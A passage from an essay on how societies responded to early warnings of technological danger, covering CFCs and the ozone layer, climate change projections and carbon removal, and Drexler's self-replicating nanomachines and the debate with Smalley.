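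Someone might well have discovered the danger of CFCs without the SST. Lovelock's measurements had nothing to do with aircraft, and Rowland's question came from his general interest in chemistry. Molina and Rowland also derived the chlorine reactions themselves before they heard about the Michigan work. The aircraft research more plausibly saved time afterwards. Without it, governments would have had to assemble the models and experts from scratch, which took the Climatic Impact Assessment Program about three years.

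This history complicates the case for putting existing dangers first. In 1971 a funder who followed that rule would have had no reason to pay for research on CFCs, because nobody had yet realised that they were dangerous. Research on a hypothetical supersonic fleet produced knowledge that applied to whatever people released into the stratosphere, because it examined a system that existed whether or not the aircraft did. A study of home fabricators would be less likely to bring the same benefit, since much of it might concern details of a machine that never works.

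### The industry's reply and the ban on aerosols

CFC manufacturers replied that Molina and Rowland had only a hypothesis. Nobody had measured a loss of ozone, and the manufacturers wanted more research before governments restricted a useful product. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. The aerosol industry sponsored an American tour by the British meteorologist Richard Scorer, who ridiculed the warning.

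Researchers could test parts of the mechanism without waiting for the ozone layer to thin. In 1975 they used balloon-borne instruments and found that CFCs reached the stratosphere and became scarcer with height, as expected if ultraviolet light was breaking them down. The next year James Anderson detected chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone. These measurements made it much harder to dismiss the warning as speculation, although they did not settle how much ozone would be lost.

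In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the basic theory. It expected some regulation to be necessary but recommended waiting up to two years for better measurements. Consumers had already started buying other products, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs from most spray cans. Sweden, Norway and Canada introduced similar bans.

Spray cans were a sensible place to start because they accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could switch cheaply to pumps, roll-on sticks or other propellants. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators because many of the older refrigerants were poisonous or flammable. The government could therefore remove a large part of the risk at low cost before it had to decide whether the evidence justified more expensive measures.

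### Why the alarm seemed to fade

After 1978 the Academy kept revising its estimate of how much ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions stayed constant. It put the loss at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982, and 2% to 4% in 1984.

The reaction that had briefly made SSTs seem harmless also made CFCs seem worse. It produces OH, which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, one of the compounds that hold chlorine in a form harmless to ozone. A faster reaction therefore meant more active chlorine and more ozone loss from CFCs. When later measurements reduced the calculated amount of OH, the estimated ozone loss from CFCs fell and the estimated loss from aircraft rose. So a single error in the chemistry could lead people to worry too much about one source and too little about the other.

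The declining estimates helped opponents of further controls. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency had proposed limiting other uses of CFCs, but it dropped the plan under President Reagan. DuPont ended most of its research on substitutes around the same time. The use of CFCs grew in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning, and by the mid-1980s world production was close to its 1974 peak.

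### The hole that the models missed

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported measurements from their station at Halley Bay. The ozone above the station, if brought down to ground level, would have formed a layer about 3 mm thick in a typical October in the 1960s, but only about 2 mm thick in October 1984. The Academy had predicted an eventual global loss of 2% to 4%, but over this part of Antarctica about a third of the springtime ozone had already gone.

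NASA's satellites had also measured the low values. The software flagged them as possible errors because they were far below anything on record, and scientists were still checking them when Farman's team published.

Models had missed the hole because they included only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air over the continent and the air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Two harmless chlorine compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, react on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

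HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas collects in the dark. When the Sun returns in spring, light splits it into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone. The nitric acid stays in the cloud particles, so less nitrogen dioxide is available to bind the chlorine again.

The ordinary chlorine cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height in spring. A different cycle takes over, in which two ClO molecules join and sunlight breaks up the pair, releasing both chlorine atoms and an oxygen molecule. This cycle can destroy most of the ozone in a layer of air within weeks.

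The estimates before 1985 gave too little warning of such a surprise. The research groups often agreed, but they all left out the same reactions, so their agreement was weak evidence that the models were complete. Someone in 1984 who allowed for unknown chemistry should have widened the Academy's range in both directions.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments had begun negotiating before anyone outside a small group knew about the ozone hole. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. The hole then made the danger vivid, though scientists still disagreed about what had caused the hole, and some blamed changes in the winds or the solar cycle.

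DuPont announced in 1986 that it would support international limits and resumed work on substitutes. American companies already faced restrictions at home and preferred rules that also covered their foreign competitors. The Reagan administration, which generally opposed regulation, pressed for a strong treaty.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 without waiting for proof of what caused the ozone hole. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, while developing countries got ten more years. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown research aircraft into the hole announced that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide was highest, which was the strongest evidence yet that chlorine was responsible.

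Halving production would not have been enough, because such long-lived gases would have kept building up. But the treaty required regular scientific reviews and made it fairly easy for governments to tighten the limits. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. The treaty was the kind of correctable policy that Collingridge recommended. By November 2026, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

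### A world without the treaty

In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. The world would have lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar losses would have lasted all year. In the 2050s, the air above the tropics would have become cold enough for ozone-destroying reactions like those over Antarctica, and ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere would have collapsed within about five years. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn would have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

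Young and colleagues added plants to a similar simulation in 2021. Extra ultraviolet light would have stunted their growth, so forests and soils would have stored less carbon. By the end of the century, this would have added 0.5 to 1°C of warming, on top of about 1.7°C from the CFCs themselves, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The figure for plants is less certain because it is extrapolated from experiments with much smaller increases in ultraviolet light.

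These simulations probably overstate what the treaty achieved. At 3% a year, production in 2065 would be about ten times what it was in 1987, and people are very unlikely to have kept increasing it for that long while they watched the ozone disappear. It would be better to compare the treaty with one that came ten or twenty years later. The simulations do show that the chemistry would not have kept ozone loss within a safe limit, and that the Academy's estimates, which assumed constant emissions, were a poor guide to the danger if production kept growing.

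### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The organization sponsors the assessments with the UN Environment Programme, and the two have published an executive summary of the 2026 edition. The full *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* is due at the end of the year and will also cover the effects of spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. As with supersonic aircraft, ozone researchers are studying the effects of a fleet that does not exist.

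The ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single year to show the trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, and its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The next year, an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, reported that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at the peak they reached in 2000.

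Recovery may also take longer than the 2022 assessment suggested. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that their use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. According to its figures, as reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), about 3.6% now escapes, use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the leaks could delay recovery at mid-latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. That date seems to use a stricter measure of recovery than the UN's 2040, so the length of the delay is more informative than the date.

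### Whether 13 years was too long

In the preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, wrote that the signal for action on CFCs came in 1974, though scientists might have missed earlier clues. He expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years as children grew up under a thinner ozone layer. Governments took 13 years to agree on limits and longer to carry them out.

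The delay mattered because CFCs last so long. If a gas has an average lifetime of 100 years, 88% of what escapes in one year is still in the air 13 years later. Manufacturers made roughly 10 million tonnes of the two main CFCs between the *Nature* paper and the treaty, and most of it was still in the atmosphere or in refrigerators and foam that would later leak. Chlorine over the Antarctic did not peak until around 2000. Waiting for visible damage before acting therefore meant accepting decades of further damage that no treaty could prevent.

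Still, an immediate worldwide ban in 1974 would have been hard to justify. The evidence was new, CFC refrigerants had no good substitutes, and safe refrigeration protects people from spoiled food. The early response was quite well judged. Scientists checked the mechanism, and within four years the United States banned the CFC uses that were easiest to replace.

The more serious mistake came between 1978 and 1985, when governments treated a lower estimate as a reason to relax. They could have capped total production, which would have cost much less than a phase-out and stopped the problem from growing. They could also have paid for research on substitutes, which would have been useful even if the danger turned out to be small, because it would have made a later ban cheaper. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.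 If research on substitutes had continued after 1980, companies might have had some to sell when Farman's team reported the ozone hole.

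## Climate change: a warning that needed no new technology

Governments agreed to limit CFCs 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. They have had much longer to respond to global warming, which also comes from technology in everyday use. Factories were burning coal long before any scientist calculated what the carbon dioxide might do to the climate. If risks from existing technology receive priority, climate change should be a clear example.

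### How carbon dioxide warms the planet

Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of this radiation, so much of the heat escapes to space only from higher, colder air, which radiates less. Adding carbon dioxide raises that level further, and the planet warms until it again loses as much energy as it receives. The extra heating, in watts per square metre, is roughly

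5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

Each doubling therefore adds about 3.7 watts, whatever the starting point. The concentration in 2026 is 54% above its pre-industrial level, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). That increase adds 2.3 watts, or 62% of the effect of a doubling.

By itself, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the surface by little more than 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, another greenhouse gas, which roughly doubles the warming. Clouds could add to the warming or reduce it, and uncertainty about them has caused much of the disagreement between estimates.

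### From a curiosity to a warning

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C. He thought people would take thousands of years to double it, and he later wrote that future generations would enjoy a better climate. The concentration has risen by about 45% in the 130 years since his calculation.

Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, collected records from weather stations and reported in 1938 that the land had warmed over the previous half-century. He attributed much of this to carbon dioxide and estimated that doubling the amount in the air would cause 2°C of warming. He thought the warming would be good for people, because it would help northern farmers and delay the next ice age. Neither man described a hazard, so their work was not a warning.

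In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess found that the oceans had absorbed most of the extra carbon dioxide so far, but Revelle noticed that the chemistry of seawater limits how much more they can take up. Many scientists had assumed that the oceans would absorb nearly all of it. Revelle and Suess called the burning of fossil fuels a "large scale geophysical experiment" and thought the build-up of carbon dioxide might become significant within decades if fuel use kept growing exponentially. In 1958 Charles Keeling began the measurements in Hawaii that showed the concentration rising steadily.

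A panel of President Johnson's science advisers gave a clear official warning in 1965. They expected about 25% more carbon dioxide in the air by 2000, enough to warm the surface by 0.6 to 4°C and perhaps change the climate markedly. The actual increase from 1965 to 2000 was about 15%. The panel's only suggestion for counteracting the warming was to spread reflective particles over the oceans, and it did not suggest burning less fuel.

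In 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney led a US National Academy of Sciences study that estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, most likely about 3°C. Two groups' models gave about 2 and 4°C, and the panel widened that range by half a degree at each end. The panel looked for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible and couldn't find one. The foreword warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late", because the oceans warm slowly and would delay much of the warming for decades.

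The UN climate panel, the IPCC, published its first report in 1990. The panel expected warming of about 0.3°C a decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C, if emissions continued to grow as usual. It calculated that stabilising carbon dioxide at its 1990 level would require an immediate cut of more than 60% in emissions from human activities.

### How accurate the projections were

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. It compared each one with the measured warming from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. A projection passed if its trend was consistent with the measured one within a 95% margin of error. Ten passed, four predicted too much warming, and three predicted too little.

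A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate these causes, Hausfather and colleagues compared projected and observed warming for a given amount of extra heating. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, for example, overestimated later warming by about 54%, partly because he expected more methane and more gases such as CFCs. The extra heating in his scenario grew 27% faster than it really did. Roughly correcting for this leaves the projection about a fifth too warm, which is within the margin of error.

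Some early successes also involved luck. Several modellers in the 1970s left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made their models too sensitive, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so the two errors partly cancelled. Projections covering a short period also pass the test more easily, because their margins of error are wide. Even so, some of the failed projections were too high and others too low, so there is little sign that climate scientists systematically exaggerated.

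Exxon's scientists did about as well. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, found 16 projections in the company's internal memos and scientific papers. Twelve came from models its own scientists built or ran, usually with academic colleagues.

| | Published models, 1970–2001 | Exxon's projections, 1977–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Projections tested | 17 | 16 |
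| Consistent with measured warming | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted too much | 4 | 2 |
| Predicted too little | 3 | 4 |
| Consistent after correcting for actual heating | 14 | 12 |

Supran and colleagues say that 63% of Exxon's projections were accurate if every scenario is counted separately, and 83% if scenarios from the same graph are counted together. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but the team used the same test as Hausfather and colleagues.

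### Where emissions and temperature stand

People emitted 38.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2025, according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). The Global Carbon Project expects 38.2 billion in 2026, roughly two thirds more than in 1990. The projected fall comes largely from the Iran conflict's effect on oil supplies, and Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) puts the change between a 1.5% fall and a 0.6% rise. With deforestation and other land-use changes included, the 2026 total should reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

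The year 2025 was 1.44°C (±0.13°C) warmer than the 1850–1900 average, according to WMO (2026). The first nine months of 2026 were about 1.47°C above that average, WMO's *State of the climate in 2026* (2026) reports, and the last four years have been the four warmest on record.

Governments have signed treaties on climate change, and they and private investors spend far more on addressing it than on almost any risk from undeveloped technology. These efforts have had some effect. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the last decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before, and solar power, wind power and electric cars now offset about two thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause. But 36 years after the IPCC's first report, emissions have not begun a sustained decline.

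Someone who wants to put existing dangers first could reply that slow progress on climate change is exactly the neglect they object to. It doesn't refute their view, which is about what people should do. But climate policy in the 1990s competed mainly with cheap energy and economic growth, not with worries about unbuilt machines, so ignoring speculative dangers would probably have done little to speed it up.

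### Why action came late

A country that cuts emissions pays for the cut, but the whole world shares the benefit. Suppose a country spends $1 billion on cuts that prevent $10 billion of damage worldwide. If 2% of that damage would have fallen on that country, it avoids only $200 million in damage for its $1 billion. Every country can be in this position even though all would gain from acting together. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy.

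Fossil fuel companies also encouraged doubt. Supran and colleagues contrast Exxon's forecasts with its public statements, such as chief executive Lee Raymond's remark in 2000 that "the science of climate change is uncertain". The company said then that nobody could yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. ExxonMobil denies having misled the public.

How much delay this caused is hard to measure. CFC manufacturers had spread doubt too, and governments still reached an agreement on CFCs fairly quickly. The bigger difference may be that fossil fuels supplied more than four fifths of the world's energy in 1990 and had no cheap replacement, whereas a spray can could use another gas. Doubt probably worked mainly because it gave people a respectable reason to avoid an expensive change.

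The slow onset of warming helped the doubters. Exxon's scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable in 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC said in 1990 that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more. A government that waited for proof in the temperature record would have waited about 20 years after Charney's study, while building power stations designed to run for 40 years.

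People also wanted to know what would happen where they lived. In 1990 the IPCC gave estimates for five regions but had little confidence in them. A farmer in the Sahel could learn that the world would warm but not whether the rains would fail, and a local politician could not tell which flood defences would be worth their cost.

### Whether early doubt was reasonable

Outcome bias makes the early warnings look more conclusive than they were, and a reasonable, honest person could have doubted them in 1970. Hausfather and colleagues point out that scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling for several decades. Some suspected that dust and smoke would outweigh carbon dioxide. The models were simple, and the ones that proved accurate did so partly because their errors cancelled out.

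Charney's study made dismissal harder to defend, although its highest estimate of warming was three times its lowest. That uncertainty was not in itself a reason to worry less. If damage rises with the square of the warming, a planner who is sure of 3°C should expect 9 units of damage, while one who thinks 1.5°C and 4.5°C are equally likely should expect 11.25.

Even people who accepted the science disagreed about how soon to make large cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus recommended modest cuts at first and deeper ones later, when societies would be richer and have better technology. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern called for strong action at once. Much of their disagreement was about how to value future harm. At Stern's discount rate of about 1.4% a year, damage worth $100 in a century counts as $25 today. At 4%, closer to the rates Nordhaus used,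 it counts as $2. This discount depends on when the harm happens, and it would apply equally to harm from a flood and harm from a technology that hasn't been developed yet.

The date when action became justified also depends on the kind of action. Measuring carbon dioxide was clearly worthwhile by 1957. By 1979 there was a good case for researching other energy sources and for saving fuel wherever that was cheap, and by 1990 there was a good case for at least modest limits on emissions. It is harder to argue that governments should have begun replacing most of their fossil fuels in 1965, when the panel's estimates of warming ranged from slight to severe.

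### How far the danger depended on the future

Nordmann contrasted global warming with speculation about human enhancement because the climate projections assumed no new capabilities. Yet the amount of warming depended on machines that nobody had built yet. People have released more than half of all fossil carbon dioxide since 1990, much of it from cars and power stations that did not exist then, although engineers already knew how to make them.

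Forecasts of energy use were less accurate than forecasts of climate physics. Arrhenius greatly underestimated how fast emissions would rise. Most later modellers overestimated it, and Hausfather and colleagues found that some had carbon dioxide rising up to twice as fast as it did. A climate scientist in 1979 could not have known how many coal plants China would build or how cheap solar panels would become. Climate change was a risk from existing technology, but its size depended partly on future technology and how much of it people would use.

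Plans to stop the warming depend much more on undeveloped technology. Anderson and Peters (2016) examined 76 scenarios that gave the world at least a 66% chance of staying below 2°C. The modellers assumed that people would remove carbon dioxide from the air on an enormous scale, in many cases about as much as the world could still emit.

Most of this removal would come from growing plants, burning them for energy, capturing the carbon dioxide and storing it underground. The plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, so storing it leaves less in the air. The crops would typically need land one to two times the area of India. In 2016 there was only one large demonstration facility, and Anderson and Peters called the technology "highly speculative".

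Carbon removal appeared so often because modellers usually assumed perfect knowledge of future technology and gave less weight to later costs. Suppose that removing a tonne will cost $200 in 60 years. At a discount rate of 5%, that is about $11 today, so a model that minimises cost will select it over cutting a tonne of emissions now for $50.

Anderson and Peters supported research on carbon removal but wanted governments to plan as if it would not work at scale. If it did work, the world would end up cooler than planned. If governments relied on it and it failed, they could not go back and make the emissions cuts they had skipped.

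### The replies, and removal since 2016

In *The promise of negative emissions*, a letter with 45 other signatories, Lackner and Kramer (2016) objected that this would sideline an option the world needed. They saw no evidence that faith in carbon removal had delayed other measures, and thought free riding by countries was enough to explain the delay. Removal might suffer less from free riding, they argued, because it requires money rather than changes in behaviour. They compared carbon removal to a life preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even if it may not save them.

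In their answer, reprinted in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016), Anderson and Peters compared relying on removal to letting someone jump into a torrent on the promise of a rescue device that nobody has developed. They pointed out that scenarios without removal involve much less fossil fuel use. This shows that removal replaces emissions cuts in the models, but not that ministers would have cut more without the promise of removal. Showing that would require comparing what governments did with and without the promise, which is difficult because they all heard it at about the same time.

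Ten years later, newer methods of removing carbon dioxide, such as machines that filter the air, still remove only about 2 million tonnes a year, while tree planting and other conventional methods remove about 2.2 billion, according to Baxter and Wilson (2026). The amount the newer methods remove in a year offsets less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions. The economist Massimo Tavoni said in Terra Daily's *Carbon dioxide removal slow to take off, alarming scientists* (2026) that interest was also much lower than two or three years earlier.

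Yet climate plans depend on carbon dioxide removal more than ever. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* (2026) explains that scientists expect warming to pass 1.5°C within a decade, so the world can meet that target only by cooling back down to it. That would take about 8.75 billion tonnes of removal a year by 2050. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortfall between national pledges and scenarios that return warming to 1.5°C at 5.2 billion tonnes a year in 2050. If newer methods supplied half of the increase in removal from today's level, they would have to grow by about 36% a year for 24 years. Few technologies other than solar power have grown at about that pace.

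Both sides of the 2016 exchange were partly right. Carbon removal has not grown as assumed in the models, and the world now needs it because emissions cuts came too slowly.

### Discounting remedies as well as dangers

A planner is inconsistent if they ignore the danger from home fabricators because nobody has built one, but count on removing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide with methods nobody has used at that scale. They should treat the remedy the same way as the danger, by estimating the chance that it will work and counting that chance only once.

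In the example above, suppose that a tonne left in the air does damage worth $150 today. Cutting it now costs $50, while relying on removal would cost $11 if removal were certain to work. If removal has a 40% chance of failing, relying on it costs 0.6 × $11 + 0.4 × $150, or about $67, so cutting now is cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance of failure is 28%. For emissions that are harder to avoid, such as those from long flights, cutting a tonne might cost $130. Relying on removal is then cheaper unless its chance of failure is above about 86%.

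This supports Anderson and Peters for the emissions that are cheap to cut, which in 2016 were a large share of the total. It doesn't support planning as if carbon removal will never work at scale, which would discount the remedy further. Their rule may still be a useful safeguard against politicians who welcome any reason to postpone a cost. In that case the politicians' bias justifies the rule, and it should be looser for emissions that nobody knows how to avoid.

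A planner can reasonably prepare for a dangerous machine that has a 5% chance of arriving, yet refuse to depend on a remedy that has a 5% chance of working, without treating the probabilities inconsistently. Both choices avoid the more harmful mistake. A small chance of success can still justify paying for research into the remedy, because failure costs only the research money.

Cheap solar power, one remedy for climate change, had not been developed in 1979. The price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s, after governments spent decades funding research and subsidising early buyers. Planning on such a fall would have been reckless in 1979, but refusing to fund solar research because cheap panels did not exist would have made climate change much harder to stop.

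## Nanotechnology: self-replicating machines and nanoparticles

Governments helped make solar panels cheap within a few decades, but nobody has built a home fabricator, although the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the machinery for one 45 years ago. His warning that such machines might copy themselves without limit became the most famous fear about nanotechnology. A separate warning concerned nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into cosmetics, stain-resistant clothing and food containers. People often discussed the two dangers together because "nanotechnology" had come to mean almost any work with structures smaller than about 100 nanometres (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre).

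### Machines that copy themselves

Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random. In *Molecular Engineering* (1981), Drexler argued that if people learned to design proteins, they could use them to build molecular machinery that held reactive molecules in exact positions. Such machinery would control where each reaction happened, so it might build objects that chemists could not make by mixing molecules.

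Drexler called these machines assemblers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and considered what would happen if one could copy itself. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, there would be about 69 billion machines after ten hours, or 36 doublings. The growth would stop when the machines ran out of energy or suitable material, so the danger depends on what they could use. Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that lived on ordinary biological matter and reduced the biosphere to dust within days. This scenario became known as grey goo.

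Drexler wanted people to consider the risks along with the benefits. Drexler (2004) later explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that he had feared the public would be so taken with cures for cancer and clean energy that it would ignore the dangers. He had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the popular idea of his work.

### Joy's deadline

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired*, brought the scenario to a much larger audience. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, worried that small groups could one day cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons had required. A self-replicating machine could also make many copies of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

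Joy thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". Physicists had earlier persuaded him that the technology might never work, or at least would not work soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy expected these electronics to become enormously profitable within a decade and to attract investment to every kind of nanotechnology.

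That was weak support for a 20-year deadline. A molecule can work as a switch without being able to build anything, and the expected profits were uncertain. No assembler had appeared by 2020.

Joy wanted scientists to give up research on self-replicating technologies. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions about robots first worried Joy, replied that such technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead (Kurzweil 2000, *Promise and Peril*). A ban would also have been hard to define, because the research that might lead to assemblers included ordinary protein engineering, chemistry and microscopy.

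A narrower rule was already available. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had cofounded, and a related institute drew up voluntary guidelines in 1999 and 2000 against making artificial replicators that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Like a ban on the last step towards mirror bacteria, this rule would have required researchers to give up almost nothing.

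### Fingers, enzymes and dry chemistry

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules, thought assemblers were physically impossible. In 2001 he argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the atoms they had to control, and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler challenged him in an open letter, and *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange that followed.

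Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together, much as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells. Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they need water. He argued that a machine that depended on enzymes could not make steel, a silicon crystal or many of the other materials in modern technology. If the machine worked without water, he said, Drexler had to explain what chemistry it would use.

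Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry factory. The machinery would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were in the right position. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could choose different molecules or aim for a different product. Smalley still objected that pushing two molecules together would usually cause some reaction, but seldom the intended one, because the surrounding atoms have to guide the reaction too. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be very short.

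Smalley was right to ask for specific reactions, because Drexler had shown at most that a class of machines was consistent with known physics, not that anyone could build them. Nordmann described this gap between physical and technical possibility. But Smalley went too far when he treated the lack of a working strategy as evidence that nobody could ever find one.

Both men also had practical reasons to care who won. Smalley had campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme and feared that frightening stories would reduce public support for it. After reading school essays in which many students worried about self-replicating robots, he complained that Drexler and his allies had "scared our children". Drexler, like Szilard, warned of a technology while urging his own side to develop it. He wanted the United States to develop molecular manufacturing before its rivals did, and compared failing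 to do so to unilateral disarmament.

### Factories that stay on the desk

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a researcher at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper that revised the warning. They argued that manufacturers would have no reason to build anything like a free-living replicator, because a factory about the size of a desktop printer would be simpler and more efficient. It would contain many tiny machines, fixed in place and supplied with prepared materials. Drexler had already described desktop-sized factories in his book *Nanosystems* (1992).

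Such a factory could still make the parts for another factory, so the number of factories could grow exponentially. But it could not spread through a forest by turning trees into copies of itself. Someone would have to design a replicator that could move, find energy and process natural materials, so an accidental grey goo disaster became much less plausible. Drexler still thought runaway replication was physically possible, but considered it a distraction from what people might do with the factories on purpose.

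Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) gives examples of deliberate misuse. Cheap factories might produce new kinds of drones, or centrifuges for enriching uranium. One country might attack another to stop it from getting the technology first. Drexler suggested building factories that could make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons, though someone who knew how to build an unrestricted factory could ignore that safeguard.

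### What the reviewers could not settle

Nordmann wanted an academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. The US Congress had requested a similar report in a 2003 law, which led to the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). Its committee found that the technical arguments used accepted science. However, many of the main ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally, and the speed, error rate and efficiency of such a system "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

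The committee reached no conclusion about Drexler's work. It compared the work both to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, published 54 years before a rocket put a satellite in orbit, and to recent studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. The committee recommended funding experiments that could connect the abstract models to something researchers could test.

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had been more dismissive in 2004, saying they had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed research. But only two pages of their report dealt with the subject, according to Open Philanthropy, and those pages seem to be more about Drexler's early assemblers than his later factories.

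Open Philanthropy interviewed five people in 2014 and 2015 and found no scientific consensus on atomically precise manufacturing. Most of them thought some form of it was plausible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix said that a dangerous version might be possible within a decade if people agreed on an approach and invested heavily, but the other three expected it to take longer. Drexler had said in 2003 that his analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny, yet the charity found few nanoscientists who knew his work well. The charity's review was brief, and its author had previously worked with Drexler.

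### The 2008 estimates

In an informal survey at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, participants estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives some of the median answers from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

| Cause of deaths | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
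| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Participants considered extinction from nanotechnology weapons ten times as likely as extinction from a nanotechnology accident, which fits the revised warning better than it fits grey goo. They also thought the weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction, and more likely than nuclear war. By contrast, in 2020 Ord put the combined risk from all human-made dangers he did not list separately, including nanotechnology, at 2% over a century.

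The survey is poor evidence of the actual risk. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are probably more worried about them than other experts, and few of them can have known much about molecular machinery. Sandberg and Bostrom say that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some people may have meant a blank as zero, and their summary omits the number of respondents. Some participants wanted governments to avoid funding technologies such as nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people developed them first.

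### How near the machines are in 2026

The experiments that the National Research Council wanted have begun. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, builds structures by pushing molecules together in a vacuum. Its researchers include Ralph Merkle, whose calculations Drexler cited in his argument with Smalley.

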